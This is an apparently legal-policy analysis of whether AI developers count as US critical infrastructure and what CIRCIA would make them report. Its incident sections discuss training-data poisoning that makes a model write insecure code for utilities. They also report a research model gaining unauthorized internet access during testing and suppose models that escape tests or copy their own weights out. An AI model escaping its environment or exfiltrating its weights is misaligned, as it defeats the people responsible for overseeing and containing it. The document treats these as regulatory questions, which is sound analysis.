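On a narrow reading, the exemption covers products such as Windows but not facilities such as Microsoft's data centers, so DHS could list most of the systems an AI developer runs. A broader reading also exempts any company whose business is making such products, which would keep DHS from listing an AI developer at all.

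The wording goes back to a failed Senate cybersecurity bill of February 2012, which would have let DHS designate critical infrastructure and set security requirements for it. According to Mondaq (2012), the bill prohibited the secretary from designating a commercial IT product, whether hardware or software. The Senate Homeland Security Committee wrote in a summary that the government would not be allowed to regulate "the design or development of information technology products".

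A revised version, U.S. Congress' *S. 3414* (2012), defined a commercial IT product as "a commercial item that organizes or communicates information electronically". The bill stalled on November 14, when a motion to end debate got 51 votes to 47, short of the 60 it needed (Congressional Research Service, *S.3414 CRS Summary*, 2012). The White House was already drafting an executive order. A revised draft dated November 21 excluded commercial IT products, according to a news report reposted by the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness as *White House revises EO draft on cybersecurity, commercial IT products excluded*.

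This history favors the narrow reading. The committee's summary suggests that senators did not want DHS telling companies how to design software. Listing a data center so that its operator gets warnings and security clearances does not raise that concern. Obama may have had other reasons for adopting the exclusion, but his wording also supports the narrow reading. He excluded commercial products but only *consumer* services, so the exclusion does not cover services sold to businesses, such as renting servers to banks. If he had wanted to exempt the whole industry, he could have exempted the IT Sector, which he named in PPD-21 on the same day.

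Little is known about how DHS has treated cloud and software companies in practice. The FBI's five sectors are a hint that some IT companies were on the first list. CISA's *Support to Critical Infrastructure at Greatest Risk ("Section 9 Report") Summary* also describes the list as one of "critical infrastructure entities", a term that does not describe products. This wording is weak evidence, because CISA was summarizing the program, not interpreting the exclusion.

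One good argument supports the broad reading of the exclusion. If DHS could list a company because most power plants run its operating system, the exclusion would achieve very little, since officials could name the maker instead of the product. The best interpretation is probably that DHS cannot list a company for what its products might do on customers' premises, but can list systems that the company runs itself.

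For an AI developer, that interpretation gives different answers for different parts of the business.

| Part of the business | Does the exclusion cover it? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot app for the public | Yes, as a consumer service |
| Model access sold to businesses | Probably not, because it is a service and the customers are not consumers |
| Weights released for download | Probably, as a commercial product |
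| Weights kept on the developer's own servers | Probably not, because customers buy the model's answers and never receive the files |

The same weights could be eligible for the list while the developer kept them secret and ineligible once it published them. This inconsistency does little harm, since nobody needs to steal files that anyone can download. It is harder to classify servers that handle requests from both consumers and businesses. DHS could reasonably list such a system for its business use, because the exclusion doesn't cover everything that consumers also use.

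### Theft of model weights

Suppose thieves could take enough explosives from a quarry to destroy a dam. The theft could lead to a catastrophe, but the dam is the vital asset, and losing the quarry would do the country little harm. Similarly, an AI developer may hold model weights whose theft could lead to a catastrophe, even though losing the developer itself would do the country little harm.

Section 9 requires DHS to decide first whether the developer's systems are critical infrastructure. They probably were not as of December 2026, judging by the evidence from outages, and the danger of theft doesn't change this under the 2001 definition.

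If a developer did pass that test, theft from it would count under section 9, because the order's standard is what an incident could "result in", whether or not anything stops working. Copying files can damage national security by itself. In June 2015, Inside Cybersecurity mentioned reports that Chinese hackers had breached the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency. The main worry in such a case is how a foreign intelligence service might use the records.

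To cause a catastrophe with stolen weights, a thief would need to copy the complete files, find enough chips to run the model, and get around its training to refuse dangerous requests. The thief would then have to use the model for something like a cyberattack on the power grid, and the grid's defenders would have to fail to stop it. A criminal gang might not be able to get enough chips, but a hostile government could plausibly manage every step. The order's "could reasonably" standard seems to require only that the catastrophe be plausible.

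US officials already treat some of this danger as real. In June 2026, Trump issued an order that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). A thief could use a stolen model before that assessment was finished. The same month, Andersen said that attackers were exploiting software flaws faster, and that AI-enhanced threats had partly prompted a new directive on how federal agencies fix such flaws (CyberScoop, *CISA is rethinking how it prioritizes risks and vulnerabilities for feds*, 2026).

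One objection is that this stretches causation too far. In 2013 the drafters were probably thinking of an intruder who opens a dam's gates or shuts down a power station, where the harm happens at the place attacked. If DHS counted every later crime that a theft made easier, it would have to consider anyone who stores hacking tools or formulas for dangerous chemicals. But the requirement that the infrastructure itself be critical already excludes most of these holders, so there is less need to read "result in" narrowly.

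A better objection is that theft may add little to what the thief could do anyway. If a model of similar ability is free to download, or the thief's own country will have one in a few months, the stolen weights give the thief at most a head start. The answer therefore depends on the model. Theft of a developer's strongest unreleased model could reasonably lead to a catastrophe, but theft of last year's model probably could not.

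Theft alone should therefore not put an AI developer on the list, even though the theft of its best model would probably meet the catastrophe standard. But a DHS official who wanted to list a developer could treat its membership in the IT Sector as proof that it was critical infrastructure, and then consider only the consequences of theft. This would misapply the order's definition, but few people would be able to object because the list is secret.

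### Outages and sabotaged training

Section 9 concerns cybersecurity incidents, so an accidental outage probably doesn't count. Andersen said that no cyberattack was connected to the November 2026 failure that grounded flights (Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*). Still, an accident is useful evidence of what an attacker could achieve by causing the same failure on purpose.

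The AI outages of 2026 slowed programming and left chatbot questions unanswered, effects that were nowhere near catastrophic. For comparison, the Senate Homeland Security Committee's 2012 summary mentioned catastrophic economic damage, or an interruption of life-sustaining services that caused mass casualties or mass evacuations. Obama did not adopt those thresholds, but they suggest what people working on the subject at the time meant by "catastrophic".

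But a deliberate attack may be more dangerous than an accident, because the attacker can choose when it happens. If security teams were using a developer's model to find and fix flaws, a hostile government could take the model offline just as it began attacking the organizations those teams defended. Losing the model might then do serious harm within hours. The loss would be catastrophic only if it made a large difference to the outcome of the attack and the defenders had no other model or tool that worked nearly as well.

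Sabotage of training is different because the harm may come months after the incident. An intruder might slip examples into the training data that teach a model to write insecure code whenever it recognizes a power company's control software. The developer could release the model without noticing, and engineers at dozens of utilities might then install the code it writes. That could reasonably cause a regional blackout.

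The training system is a poor candidate for critical infrastructure, however. If it broke down for a week, customers could keep using the existing models, and the main effect would be a delay to the next one. DHS would have a better case for listing the system that serves the finished model, if enough utilities depended on it. DHS could then treat sabotaged training as one way of attacking that system.

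Sabotage is also where the IT exclusion matters most. The harm would reach the power companies through software the model had written, and a model's training is part of its design and development, which the senators in 2012 had wanted to protect from regulation. The exclusion would probably cover weights released for download. If the model ran on the developer's own servers, DHS could argue that it was listing a system the company runs, though the developer could reasonably reply that DHS's real concern was the quality of the product.

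### Systemically important entities

Officials and members of Congress have since tried to replace or improve on the Section 9 list. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission recommended in 2020 that Congress create a legal category of "systemically important critical infrastructure", whose owners would get more government help and have more duties. Representative John Katko introduced a bill to create one in 2021. The House included a version by Representative Jim Langevin in its annual defense bill in 2022, but the final law left it out. No version became law, so these efforts did not affect the IT exclusion.

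In NSM-22, Biden created a list of systemically important entities without waiting for Congress. He told CISA to identify organizations that "own, operate, or otherwise control" critical infrastructure whose "disruption or malfunction" could cause nationally significant and cascading harm. Sector agencies can nominate organizations, and CISA consults other agencies and outside groups before deciding.

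A developer that rents its computing could qualify more easily under this wording, because it still controls the software that serves its models. The cause of a failure no longer matters, so an accidental outage would count as much as an attack. A sabotaged model that gives bad answers would count as malfunctioning. Theft fits worse than it does under section 9, because it neither disrupts the developer's own copy of the model nor makes it malfunction. The harm must now be national and spread from one system to others, so a catastrophe confined to one region might not be enough.

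Biden neither repeated nor revoked the IT exclusion. It applies to what the Secretary of Homeland Security identifies "under this section", meaning section 9 of Obama's order. CISA makes the newer list under NSM-22, so it seems free to name an IT company for any reason that meets Biden's standard.

Because the new list also serves as the old one, it is unclear whether a company on it has Section 9 status if the exclusion would have kept that company off the old list. A president can change an earlier order, but Biden's silence about the exclusion is weak evidence that he meant to change it. The cautious solution would be for CISA to treat such a company as systemically important but deny it anything reserved for Section 9 entities. This problem would seldom arise on the narrow reading of the exclusion, because both lists could include a company for the systems it runs.

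An AI developer would still have to control critical infrastructure to be on Biden's list. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2024 that he set no deadline for the list and gave agencies no standard metrics for identifying priority assets, which leaves CISA a lot of discretion. If Trump rescinded NSM-22 and left Obama's order alone, DHS would again have to compile the list under section 9, and the exclusion would fully apply.

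### The turn to "crown jewels"

Andersen thinks Section 9 designations have not worked well. In June 2026 he said the government congratulates a company on becoming a Section 9 entity but tells it nothing precise enough to act on. He would rather tell a company which function makes it critical, then discuss the assets behind that function. His example, according to CyberScoop, was a major bank, whose role in the bulk payment system matters far more than a local branch.

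The same approach would suit an AI developer. If CISA decided that Anthropic was important because several utilities relied on its models, CISA and the company could limit their discussion to the servers that handle those utilities' requests and how quickly Anthropic could restore them, leaving out the consumer app and next year's training run.

By November 2026, CISA had chosen about 100 companies for its first talks. *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026) describes the selection. The Homeland Defense Working Group, an intergovernmental group, identified companies providing the functions most important to the economy, public health and safety, national security and defense. CISA compared them with five to six years of intelligence about what foreign adversaries seemed to value, including where they had gained access in advance and where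 they were spending research money. Companies that appeared in both went on the list.

CISA has not published the names on the list. An AI developer would probably do well on the intelligence test, because its model weights are an obvious target for spies. But intelligence going back to 2020 or 2021 includes years before ChatGPT, so it could understate how attractive developers have become to adversaries. The larger obstacle is the test of functions, which depends on how much the country relies on the developer's models.

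CISA could also bring a developer into the talks as a supplier. Andersen told Starks that if a port were especially important, CISA would need to talk to its energy and telecommunications providers as well as its operator. The same would presumably apply to an AI developer if the port could not schedule its cranes without the developer's model. Andersen also wanted IT and cybersecurity providers to take part, and he described nothing like the IT exclusion. The exclusion would not apply anyway, because the talks are a CISA program rather than a designation under section 9.

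Some of the talks include assessments under CI Fortify, a program CISA announced in May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) explains that CISA is asking operators, in nonbinding guidance, to plan for a crisis in which the internet, phone service and outside vendors may be unreliable. A utility that followed this guidance would have to be able to run without a remote AI model. If most utilities did so, the country would be safer and AI developers would have a weaker claim to be critical infrastructure.

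CISA's wider plans give little sign that it will single out AI developers. Its October 2026 strategy pays special attention to supply chains and mentions AI only briefly, according to *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026). The "crown jewels" approach may also depend on who runs the agency. Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, Palantir's chief information security officer, as permanent director. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reported that the Senate had scheduled a confirmation hearing for November 19. A new director could drop the list of 100 companies without changing any law, whereas section 9 would remain in force until a president revoked it.

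## Incident reporting under CIRCIA

Belonging to a critical infrastructure sector has so far required almost nothing of AI developers. CIRCIA, the 2022 incident-reporting law, is likely to change this. Once CISA's delayed final rule takes effect, the law will require many companies in the 16 sectors to report serious cyberattacks and ransom payments to CISA, and the large AI developers will almost certainly be among them.

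### The duty to report

*Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022), the act's text in the U.S. Code, gives a covered entity 72 hours to report a covered cyber incident to CISA. The 72 hours start when the company reasonably believes the incident has happened, so a company that takes months to notice an intruder has not missed the deadline. A covered entity that pays a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack itself was too minor to report. A reporting company must also preserve relevant data and send CISA any substantial new information until the incident is over.

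A covered entity under the act must be "in a critical infrastructure sector, as defined in Presidential Policy Directive 21", and meet criteria in CISA's final rule. Companies that sell access to AI models meet the first condition under CISA's broad reading of who belongs to a sector.

CIRCIA refers to PPD-21, which Biden rescinded in April 2024, less than four weeks after CISA published its proposed rule. The rescission probably doesn't affect CIRCIA's coverage, because courts usually read a law that cites a specific document as adopting the version in force when Congress passed the law. When Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, PPD-21 was in force and listed the IT Sector. On that reading, CIRCIA would still cover AI developers even if Trump revoked NSM-22.

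### Two routes to coverage

Under CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), a company in a critical infrastructure sector would be a covered entity if it either exceeds the Small Business Administration's size limit for its industry or meets at least one of a list of criteria that apply regardless of size.

To support the size route, CISA cited Verizon's data on security incidents. In one recent year, organizations with more than 1,000 employees accounted for 489 of the 1,183 incidents where Verizon knew the victim's size. Only about 0.1% of US companies with any employees are that large. Large companies may be overrepresented partly because they are better at noticing attacks, but that is also a reason to want their reports.

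For information technology, a company of any size would qualify if it does one of the following:

- knowingly supplies or supports IT products or services for the federal government
- develops and still sells, licenses or maintains software with certain sensitive traits, such as running with elevated privileges or having direct access to computing or networking resources
- makes, sells or integrates hardware or software for operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment
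- performs functions related to domain names

The software criterion also covers programs that depend directly on a component with one of the sensitive traits. Most modern programs depend on some component that opens network connections, so the criterion, read literally, would cover even a twelve-person firm that makes booking software for hair salons. CISA presumably did not intend this, since the size limit would then exempt almost no software companies.

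A company can also qualify under another sector's criteria, regardless of which sector it considers itself part of. An AI developer that handles sensitive defense information under a Pentagon contract, and must already report cyber incidents to the Defense Department, would qualify on that basis alone. A cloud company that sells internet access would also qualify.

Congress told CISA to base the criteria on how much harm disrupting or compromising a company could do, how likely attackers are to target it, and how much an attack on it would help someone disrupt critical infrastructure. CISA does not think a company has to score highly on all three factors. Its example is a company with sensitive intellectual property whose compromise could seriously damage national or economic security, even if it would not help anyone disrupt infrastructure. This example closely fits a frontier developer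 and its model weights, although CISA did not mention AI in it.

### A worked example

The Small Business Administration sets a separate size limit for each industry code. Dollar limits normally apply to a company's average annual receipts over its last five fiscal years. None of the likely codes was written for AI developers. Software publishing (code 513210) seems the best fit for a company that sells models and coding agents, and in 2024 its limit was $47 million. The limit for cloud and web hosting companies (518210) was $40 million. A laboratory that only does research might fall under a scientific research code (541715), where the limit was 1,000 employees.

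Suppose a frontier developer took in $10 billion last year, less than OpenAI or Anthropic now takes in annually, and nothing in the previous four years. Its five-year average would be $2 billion, more than 40 times the limit. Which industry code applies hardly matters, because the developer would also be far above the cloud limit, and the leading developers have more than 1,000 employees. The other companies in the table are also hypothetical.

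| Company | Size limit | Actual size | Over the limit? | Meets an IT criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | $47 million | $2 billion average receipts | Yes | Yes, if it has federal customers or its coding agent has privileged access |
| Small lab selling a chatbot | $47 million | $6 million average receipts, 30 employees | No | Only on a literal reading of the software criterion |
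| Research lab with no sales | 1,000 employees | 200 employees, $3 billion from investors | No | Probably not |
| Cloud provider | $40 million | $3 billion average receipts | Yes | Very likely, through its federal customers or the software that manages its servers |

The small lab would become a covered entity if it sold a federal agency a $50,000 subscription, because the criterion has no minimum contract value. It would also qualify if it released a coding agent that could run commands on customers' computers with administrator privileges. If a reseller passed the lab's chatbot on to an agency without telling the lab, the sale would not count, because the lab has to supply the government knowingly.

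The research lab falls into a gap in the proposal. Investors' money doesn't count as receipts, so a lab could spend billions of dollars on training and still be a small business. It might hold weights that a foreign government wanted to steal, and such a theft is the kind of harm Congress told CISA to consider. But with no product and no federal customers, the lab would meet none of the IT criteria, and the case for placing it in the IT Sector at all is weak. If a large corporation controlled the lab, the result would probably be different, because the Small Business Administration generally counts a company's affiliates when measuring its size.

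Coverage applies to the whole company. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, by Covington & Burling lawyers Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), points out that an incident would be reportable even if the affected systems were not critical infrastructure. If a hacker stole a frontier developer's payroll records, the developer might have to report the breach even though those records are not vital to the country.

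### What counts as an incident

Under the proposal, a cyber incident is something that actually jeopardizes an information system, or the information on it, "without lawful authority". It must be reported if it leads to any one of four results:

1. a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
2. a serious effect on the safety and resilience of the company's operations
3. a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services
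4. unauthorized access to its systems or nonpublic information through a compromised cloud provider, other hosting or managed service provider, or supply chain

An incident is reportable only if it has actually caused harm. A phishing email that the company's filters block is not reportable, and neither is a software flaw that nobody has exploited. CISA interprets the act as requiring this, since it excludes incidents that put systems in imminent danger without actually harming them.

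**Theft of model weights** is the clearest case. CISA's examples of incidents that would probably qualify include intentionally taking sensitive data without authorization, such as by downloading it to a flash drive. Theft of a frontier model's weights would be a substantial loss of confidentiality, even if the developer's service never went down. The fact that the developer keeps its own copy makes no difference here, although it does under the 2001 definition.

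Some thefts would be harder to classify. A thief who copied a small, useless fraction of the files might not have caused a substantial loss, though an intruder with lasting access to the system probably would have. A rival might send a model millions of questions and train a cheaper imitation on the answers. The developer would have a weak case for calling this a cyber incident if the rival used ordinary paid accounts, since that would probably break only the developer's terms of service, but a stronger one if the accounts were stolen.

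Suppose a developer discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday that a hacker has used malicious code to copy its weights and is threatening to publish them. The developer has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to report the theft to CISA. If it pays the hacker at noon on Tuesday, it must either report the payment by noon on Wednesday or send one joint report on the theft and the payment by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the hacker had only threatened to break in, and the developer had neither suffered harm nor paid, it would not have to report anything.

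A long outage is reportable only if it has a qualifying cause. CISA's examples of incidents likely to be reportable include an attack that floods a developer's servers with traffic and keeps customers out for an extended period. A week-long outage caused by an engineer's faulty update would not be reportable, however much harm it did, because the engineer had authority to make the change. CISA also excludes honest mistakes by contractors working at the owner's request. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's explanations for the outages of September 3, 2026, were complete, neither company would have had to report.

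The proposal doesn't specify how many hours an outage must last to count as "extended." CISA would not normally expect a report if a company's public website was down for a few minutes, but it notes that a short interruption might matter more if the website is a core part of the service, as it is for a webmail provider. A chatbot company's website is similarly central to its service.

Early in an outage, the developer may not know the cause. It would still have to report the outage if it reasonably believed that somebody might have caused it without authorization and the effects were serious enough. It could not wait to confirm an attack before reporting, but it would not have to report once it was certain the cause was an accident.

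If hackers disabled a cloud provider and this took a developer's models offline, the developer would have to report its own disruption. The provider would have to report only if it was a covered entity and the attack had seriously affected its own systems or business. CISA could therefore receive several reports about one attack, which would help it see how many companies depended on the provider.

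The definition could arguably apply to the Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centers, since they took information offline and the proposal counts serious disruptions "regardless of cause". But all of CISA's examples involve digital attacks, and few people would call a drone strike a cyber incident. Fein and colleagues add that the final rule may not specify whether it applies to infrastructure outside the United States.

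**A poisoned training set** is a harder case because the answer depends on how the data was poisoned. If an intruder broke into the developer's storage and altered the data, the developer would have to report it if the loss of integrity to information on its system was substantial. Even a few strange sentences in trillions of words would be a substantial loss if they taught the model to write insecure code for power companies.

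If the intruder instead altered the data at a supplier before the developer downloaded it, the supply chain would be compromised, but the fourth result would apply only if the intruder also gained access to the developer's own systems or nonpublic information. The first result could still apply because it includes losses of integrity that begin with a supplier.

An attacker could corrupt a model by publishing thousands of misleading web pages and waiting for developers to collect them as training data. Because the developer would copy the pages itself and nobody would enter a computer without permission, this probably isn't a cyber incident under the proposed definition, even if the resulting model is just as dangerous as one altered through a break-in. A developer worried about such an attack could still report it, since the act allows voluntary reports of incidents outside the requirement.

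In all of these cases, the developer might not discover the problem until long after it released the model, and its 72 hours to report would start then. A utility that installed the model's insecure code would have nothing to report until someone exploited the weakness.

**A model that gains internet access during testing** fits the definition worst. OpenAI reported that one of its research models gained unauthorized internet access in September 2026. A human intruder who opened the same connection would clearly be acting without lawful authority, but OpenAI owned the system and had chosen to run the model on it.

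The proposal excludes incidents that "an entity" causes in good faith at the system owner's specific request. CISA had in mind, for example, security testers whom a company hires to attack its own network. CISA does not count software as an entity, so a model can't qualify, but the employees testing it could. If they told the model to try to escape and it succeeded, the exclusion would probably apply, because the event would resemble an authorized security test that went further than planned.

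If the model had been working on an unrelated task and found its own way onto the internet, nobody would have requested the escape, so the exclusion for requested incidents would fit poorly. A developer could still argue that nothing happened without lawful authority, since no outsider was involved. That argument is weak because CISA recognizes that an employee who gains access without permission can cause a reportable incident. The definition depends on whether the event was authorized and does not require an outside attacker.

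Even then, the developer would have to report only if the access led to one of the four results. Internet access creates a risk that the model will send out secrets, but the risk alone is not enough, so if the OpenAI model gained only internet access, the incident was probably not reportable. If a model copied its own weights to an outside server, the developer would have lost the weights' confidentiality and would probably have to report. Obtaining administrator passwords might also be enough, since CISA says that even brief access to such credentials could be a substantial loss.

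A model might also use its connection to break into another company's computers. If that company was a covered entity, it would normally have to report the incident, because it suffered the harm. The developer might have nothing to report under CIRCIA, although it would know far more about what had happened.

CISA says that if a company shuts down its own systems to contain a malicious attack, the shutdown can make the incident reportable. A developer that stopped all training for two weeks after a model escaped might therefore have disrupted its business badly enough to make the incident reportable. But CISA was discussing attacks by people acting in bad faith, and it is unclear whether a model's behavior during a test counts as such an attack.

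CISA can hardly be blamed for this uncertainty, since it was writing about hackers in 2024 and Congress set most of the definition. CIRCIA therefore deals well with attacks on AI developers but badly with accidents involving their models. State incident-reporting laws for frontier AI are a more natural place to look for rules about such accidents.

### What a report contains

A report must describe the affected systems, the flaws the attacker exploited, the defenses in place, and the kinds of information the attacker may have obtained. A developer reporting the theft of model weights would therefore have to explain how its security failed.

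The proposed form also asks which critical infrastructure sector or sectors the company "considers itself" to be in. In its first mandatory report, an AI developer would therefore tell the government in writing that it belonged to a sector, probably Information Technology. This would be better evidence of membership than a seat on an industry council, but it would still be the company's opinion and not CISA's finding. It also would not establish whether the stolen weights were themselves critical infrastructure.

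Some developers might have to report the same incident more than once. The act excuses a company from reporting to CISA if it sends substantially similar information to another federal agency on a similar schedule and CISA has an agreement with that agency. According to Fein and colleagues, CISA did not identify in its proposal any existing requirement that would qualify. A developer with defense contracts might therefore have to report a theft to both CISA and the Pentagon.

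### Enforcement

Before CISA can act on an unreported incident, its director needs some reason to believe that a covered entity failed to report it. That reason could come from a news story or from information elsewhere in the government. The director can then ask the company for information and, if it does not answer adequately within 72 hours, issue a subpoena. The director cannot delegate the power to issue subpoenas.

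If the company ignores the subpoena, the director can refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can sue in federal court. A judge can treat continued refusal as contempt of court. The act sets no fine for failing to report, so a developer that missed the deadline but answered CISA's first questions might face no direct penalty.

The act gives companies a good reason to answer CISA's initial request before it issues a subpoena. An answer to that request gets the same legal protection as an ordinary report. If the answer to a subpoena suggests grounds for prosecution or regulatory action, CISA's director can pass it to prosecutors or regulators, who may use it. Before using these powers, the director must consider how hard it was to tell whether a reportable incident had occurred. This should help a developer that made an honest mistake about an unusual event, such as a model's escape from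 a test environment.

The act also mentions suspension and debarment, the procedures by which the government stops doing business with a company. CISA proposed to refer some cases to the officials who handle these procedures. Losing large federal contracts could be a much greater threat to a developer than a lawsuit over a subpoena, though suspension or debarment would matter little to a developer that sold only to private customers.

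These powers are probably strong enough for a public incident, such as an attack that takes a popular chatbot offline for days. They are weaker for the theft of model weights, which the public might never hear about. A developer that wanted to hide a theft would mainly worry that an employee would talk, that the model would appear online, or that US intelligence agencies would discover who had it.

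### The long wait for a final rule

The act gave CISA 18 months after publishing the proposal to issue a final rule, but CISA missed that deadline in early October 2025. In February 2026 it announced online town halls for March and April, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Companies had complained that the proposal covered too many businesses and would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes part of the delay to a shutdown at DHS.

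At the town halls in June, many participants asked CISA to narrow the definition of a covered entity, and many wanted it to drop the size criterion altogether. Fein and colleagues report that officials made no promises but repeatedly asked for specific wording and objective criteria, especially for the sector-specific route. Officials responded similarly to complaints about the definition of an incident. Based on these responses, Fein and colleagues expected CISA to make technical changes but keep the main requirements.

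Incidents that start at a cloud company or another supplier were also an open issue. In its 2024 proposal, CISA asked for comments on the problems a company might face in understanding or reporting an incident at a supplier that was not itself a covered entity. This would matter to a developer whose cloud provider was slow to explain a failure. CIRCIA would require the provider to inform CISA, not its customers, so Fein and colleagues advise companies to require prompt notification in their contracts.

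In July, the administration set September 2026 as its target for publishing the final rule. Late that month, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the rule fit with existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). If so, the final rule may do more than the proposal did to spare companies from reporting twice.

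CISA sent the final rule to the White House budget office on October 1, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). The draft was not public, and *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an October 2026 post from Wiley, said it was unclear how much CISA had changed the rule. The post also said companies could still request meetings with the budget office. The office has often cleared final rules within a few weeks, but its review can take 90 days, which would be until the end of December.

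The review was still under way on November 10, when Mascellino reported that CISA had expanded its existing incident reporting form. The new version uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hacking techniques, to collect details of attackers' methods. CISA could make this change before the final rule, but the change did not create a duty to report under CIRCIA.

### What the final text could change

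CISA cannot change some of these results by rule because they come from the act itself. The act fixes the two deadlines and the steps from a request for information to a lawsuit. CISA also cannot require reports from companies outside the critical infrastructure sectors, or reports of purely accidental outages.

The criteria for covered entities are less certain. If CISA dropped the size criterion, a frontier developer would still be covered if it sold to the federal government, and probably if its coding agents ran with privileged access. It would fall outside the rule only if CISA also narrowed the software criterion and the developer had no federal customers. The large cloud providers are in a similar position. A small lab selling a chatbot could benefit from a clearer software criterion, because it would know whether an ordinary networking component made it a covered entity.

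CISA could also raise the threshold for a reportable incident, but it can't go below the minimum that Congress set. A higher threshold might exclude a short attack on a chatbot or slight tampering with training data. It would be very unlikely to exclude the theft of a frontier model's weights, because Congress told CISA to consider the sensitivity of the data.

The least settled question is how the rule would treat a model that escapes from a test. CISA could resolve much of the uncertainty by adding one example to its list. If the final rule doesn't address this, a developer's lawyers will have to decide within 72 hours whether their own software acted without lawful authority. They may well ask CISA, as the agency tells unsure companies to do in its proposal.

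## Federal services, legal protections and other laws that use the term

Besides CIRCIA, the incident reporting law, the term "critical infrastructure" appears in laws that offer companies help, keep their information confidential, screen foreign investors and punish hackers. These laws do not all define it the same way. An AI developer already qualifies for most of the help, either because it belongs to the IT Sector or because the help is not limited to critical infrastructure.

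### CISA's free services

In its August 2026 article on designating AI, CyberScoop reported that designation brings access to federal services, many of them free. These services include incident response, help keeping operations running, cybersecurity software and tailored threat intelligence. The article also lists Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, though CISA built that program mainly to monitor federal agencies' networks.

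A developer doesn't need a new designation to ask for most of these services. The law that sets out CISA's cybersecurity work directs it to provide technical assistance and incident response to "non-Federal entities" on request, and does not require them to own critical infrastructure. CISA offers some services, such as free scans of internet-facing systems for known flaws, specifically to critical infrastructure organizations, but it interprets the sectors broadly enough that a developer should qualify. No company has a right to any of these services, because the law leaves the decision to CISA.

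A free scan is worth a lot to a rural water utility with one computer technician but very little to OpenAI. A large developer would gain more from intelligence it cannot collect itself, such as a warning that a foreign government has started targeting its employees.

CISA may not have enough people to provide much of that. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, told Axios in May 2026 that the agency lacked "the bench strength" to take its usual part in policy discussions. Jen Easterly, a former CISA director, had called on the government that month to empower CISA to work with frontier AI labs and cloud providers.

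The White House has dealt with AI developers through other channels. In July 2026 it announced a group in which developers and providers of essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). In October, Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnship challenges* (2026) reported that CISA was also absent from a White House AI task force. Geller's follow-up, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026), reported experts' warnings that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

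On November 12 the task force discussed standards for AI developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters story. A developer's access to these discussions seems to depend on White House interest in its models and probably has little to do with its sector.

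### Security clearances

Executive Order 13636 requires DHS to speed up security clearances for suitable employees of critical infrastructure owners and operators, with priority for those on the Section 9 list. The order uses the 2001 definition, so an AI developer whose systems don't meet it isn't entitled to faster processing, even if the developer belongs to the IT Sector.

A clearance could still help a developer. A cleared security officer might read a classified report on how a foreign intelligence service planned to steal model weights, while a colleague without a clearance would have to wait for a version with the important details removed. But the officer could not share those details with the engineers fixing the problem unless they had clearances too.

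Developers that do classified work for the government can get clearances through the system for federal contractors, so being on the Section 9 list would at most speed up the process. Listing would matter more to a developer that has valuable model weights but no classified contracts.

### Keeping submitted information confidential

If a company gives the government a document describing a weakness in its systems, a journalist could request it under the Freedom of Information Act, or a customer could use it in a lawsuit. Congress reduced these risks with the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which protects security information that companies voluntarily give to DHS.

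DHS cannot release protected information under the Freedom of Information Act, and state and local governments that receive it cannot release it under their own disclosure laws. No one, including the government, can use the submission directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent if the company submitted it in good faith. A federal employee who knowingly discloses it without authorization can go to prison for up to a year. The government can still use the information in criminal investigations and give it to Congress.

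The act uses the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure, but it also covers information about "protected systems". These include any service or computer system that "directly or indirectly affects the viability" of a critical infrastructure facility. An AI developer that supplies such a facility can therefore qualify under the act even if none of its own assets are critical.

Suppose a water treatment plant uses a developer's model to choose chemical doses, and the developer discovers that an attacker could trick the model into choosing a dangerous one. If the plant is critical infrastructure, the developer can send CISA its analysis with a written request for protection, and CISA would have to refuse if a newspaper requested the analysis. If the plant's owner later sued, the owner could not use the analysis sent to CISA but could still demand the developer's internal records, because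 the act protects the submission and not the underlying facts.

The act fits the theft of model weights less well. A report on how the weights were stolen would qualify if they were themselves critical infrastructure, or if the model supported a critical facility and the theft exposed a way to attack it. If the model were used only for something like writing marketing copy, the developer would have to rely on other protections, such as the general exemption for confidential business information. The act also doesn't protect information that an agency has used its legal powers to demand, though CIRCIA has separate protections for mandatory incident reports.

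### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The most useful legal protection for AI developers is in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It lets any private company, whether or not it counts as critical infrastructure, share technical information about cyber threats with other companies and the government. People often call the act CISA 2015, but it didn't create the agency known as CISA, which dates from 2018.

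The act blocks lawsuits against a company for sharing threat information if the company follows the act's rules. The company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. When it shares with the federal government, it generally has to use the channel DHS runs to be protected. The act also exempts this sharing from antitrust law, so rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic can warn each other about an attack. Sharing is voluntary, and the act restricts the government's use of shared information to regulate the company that provided it.

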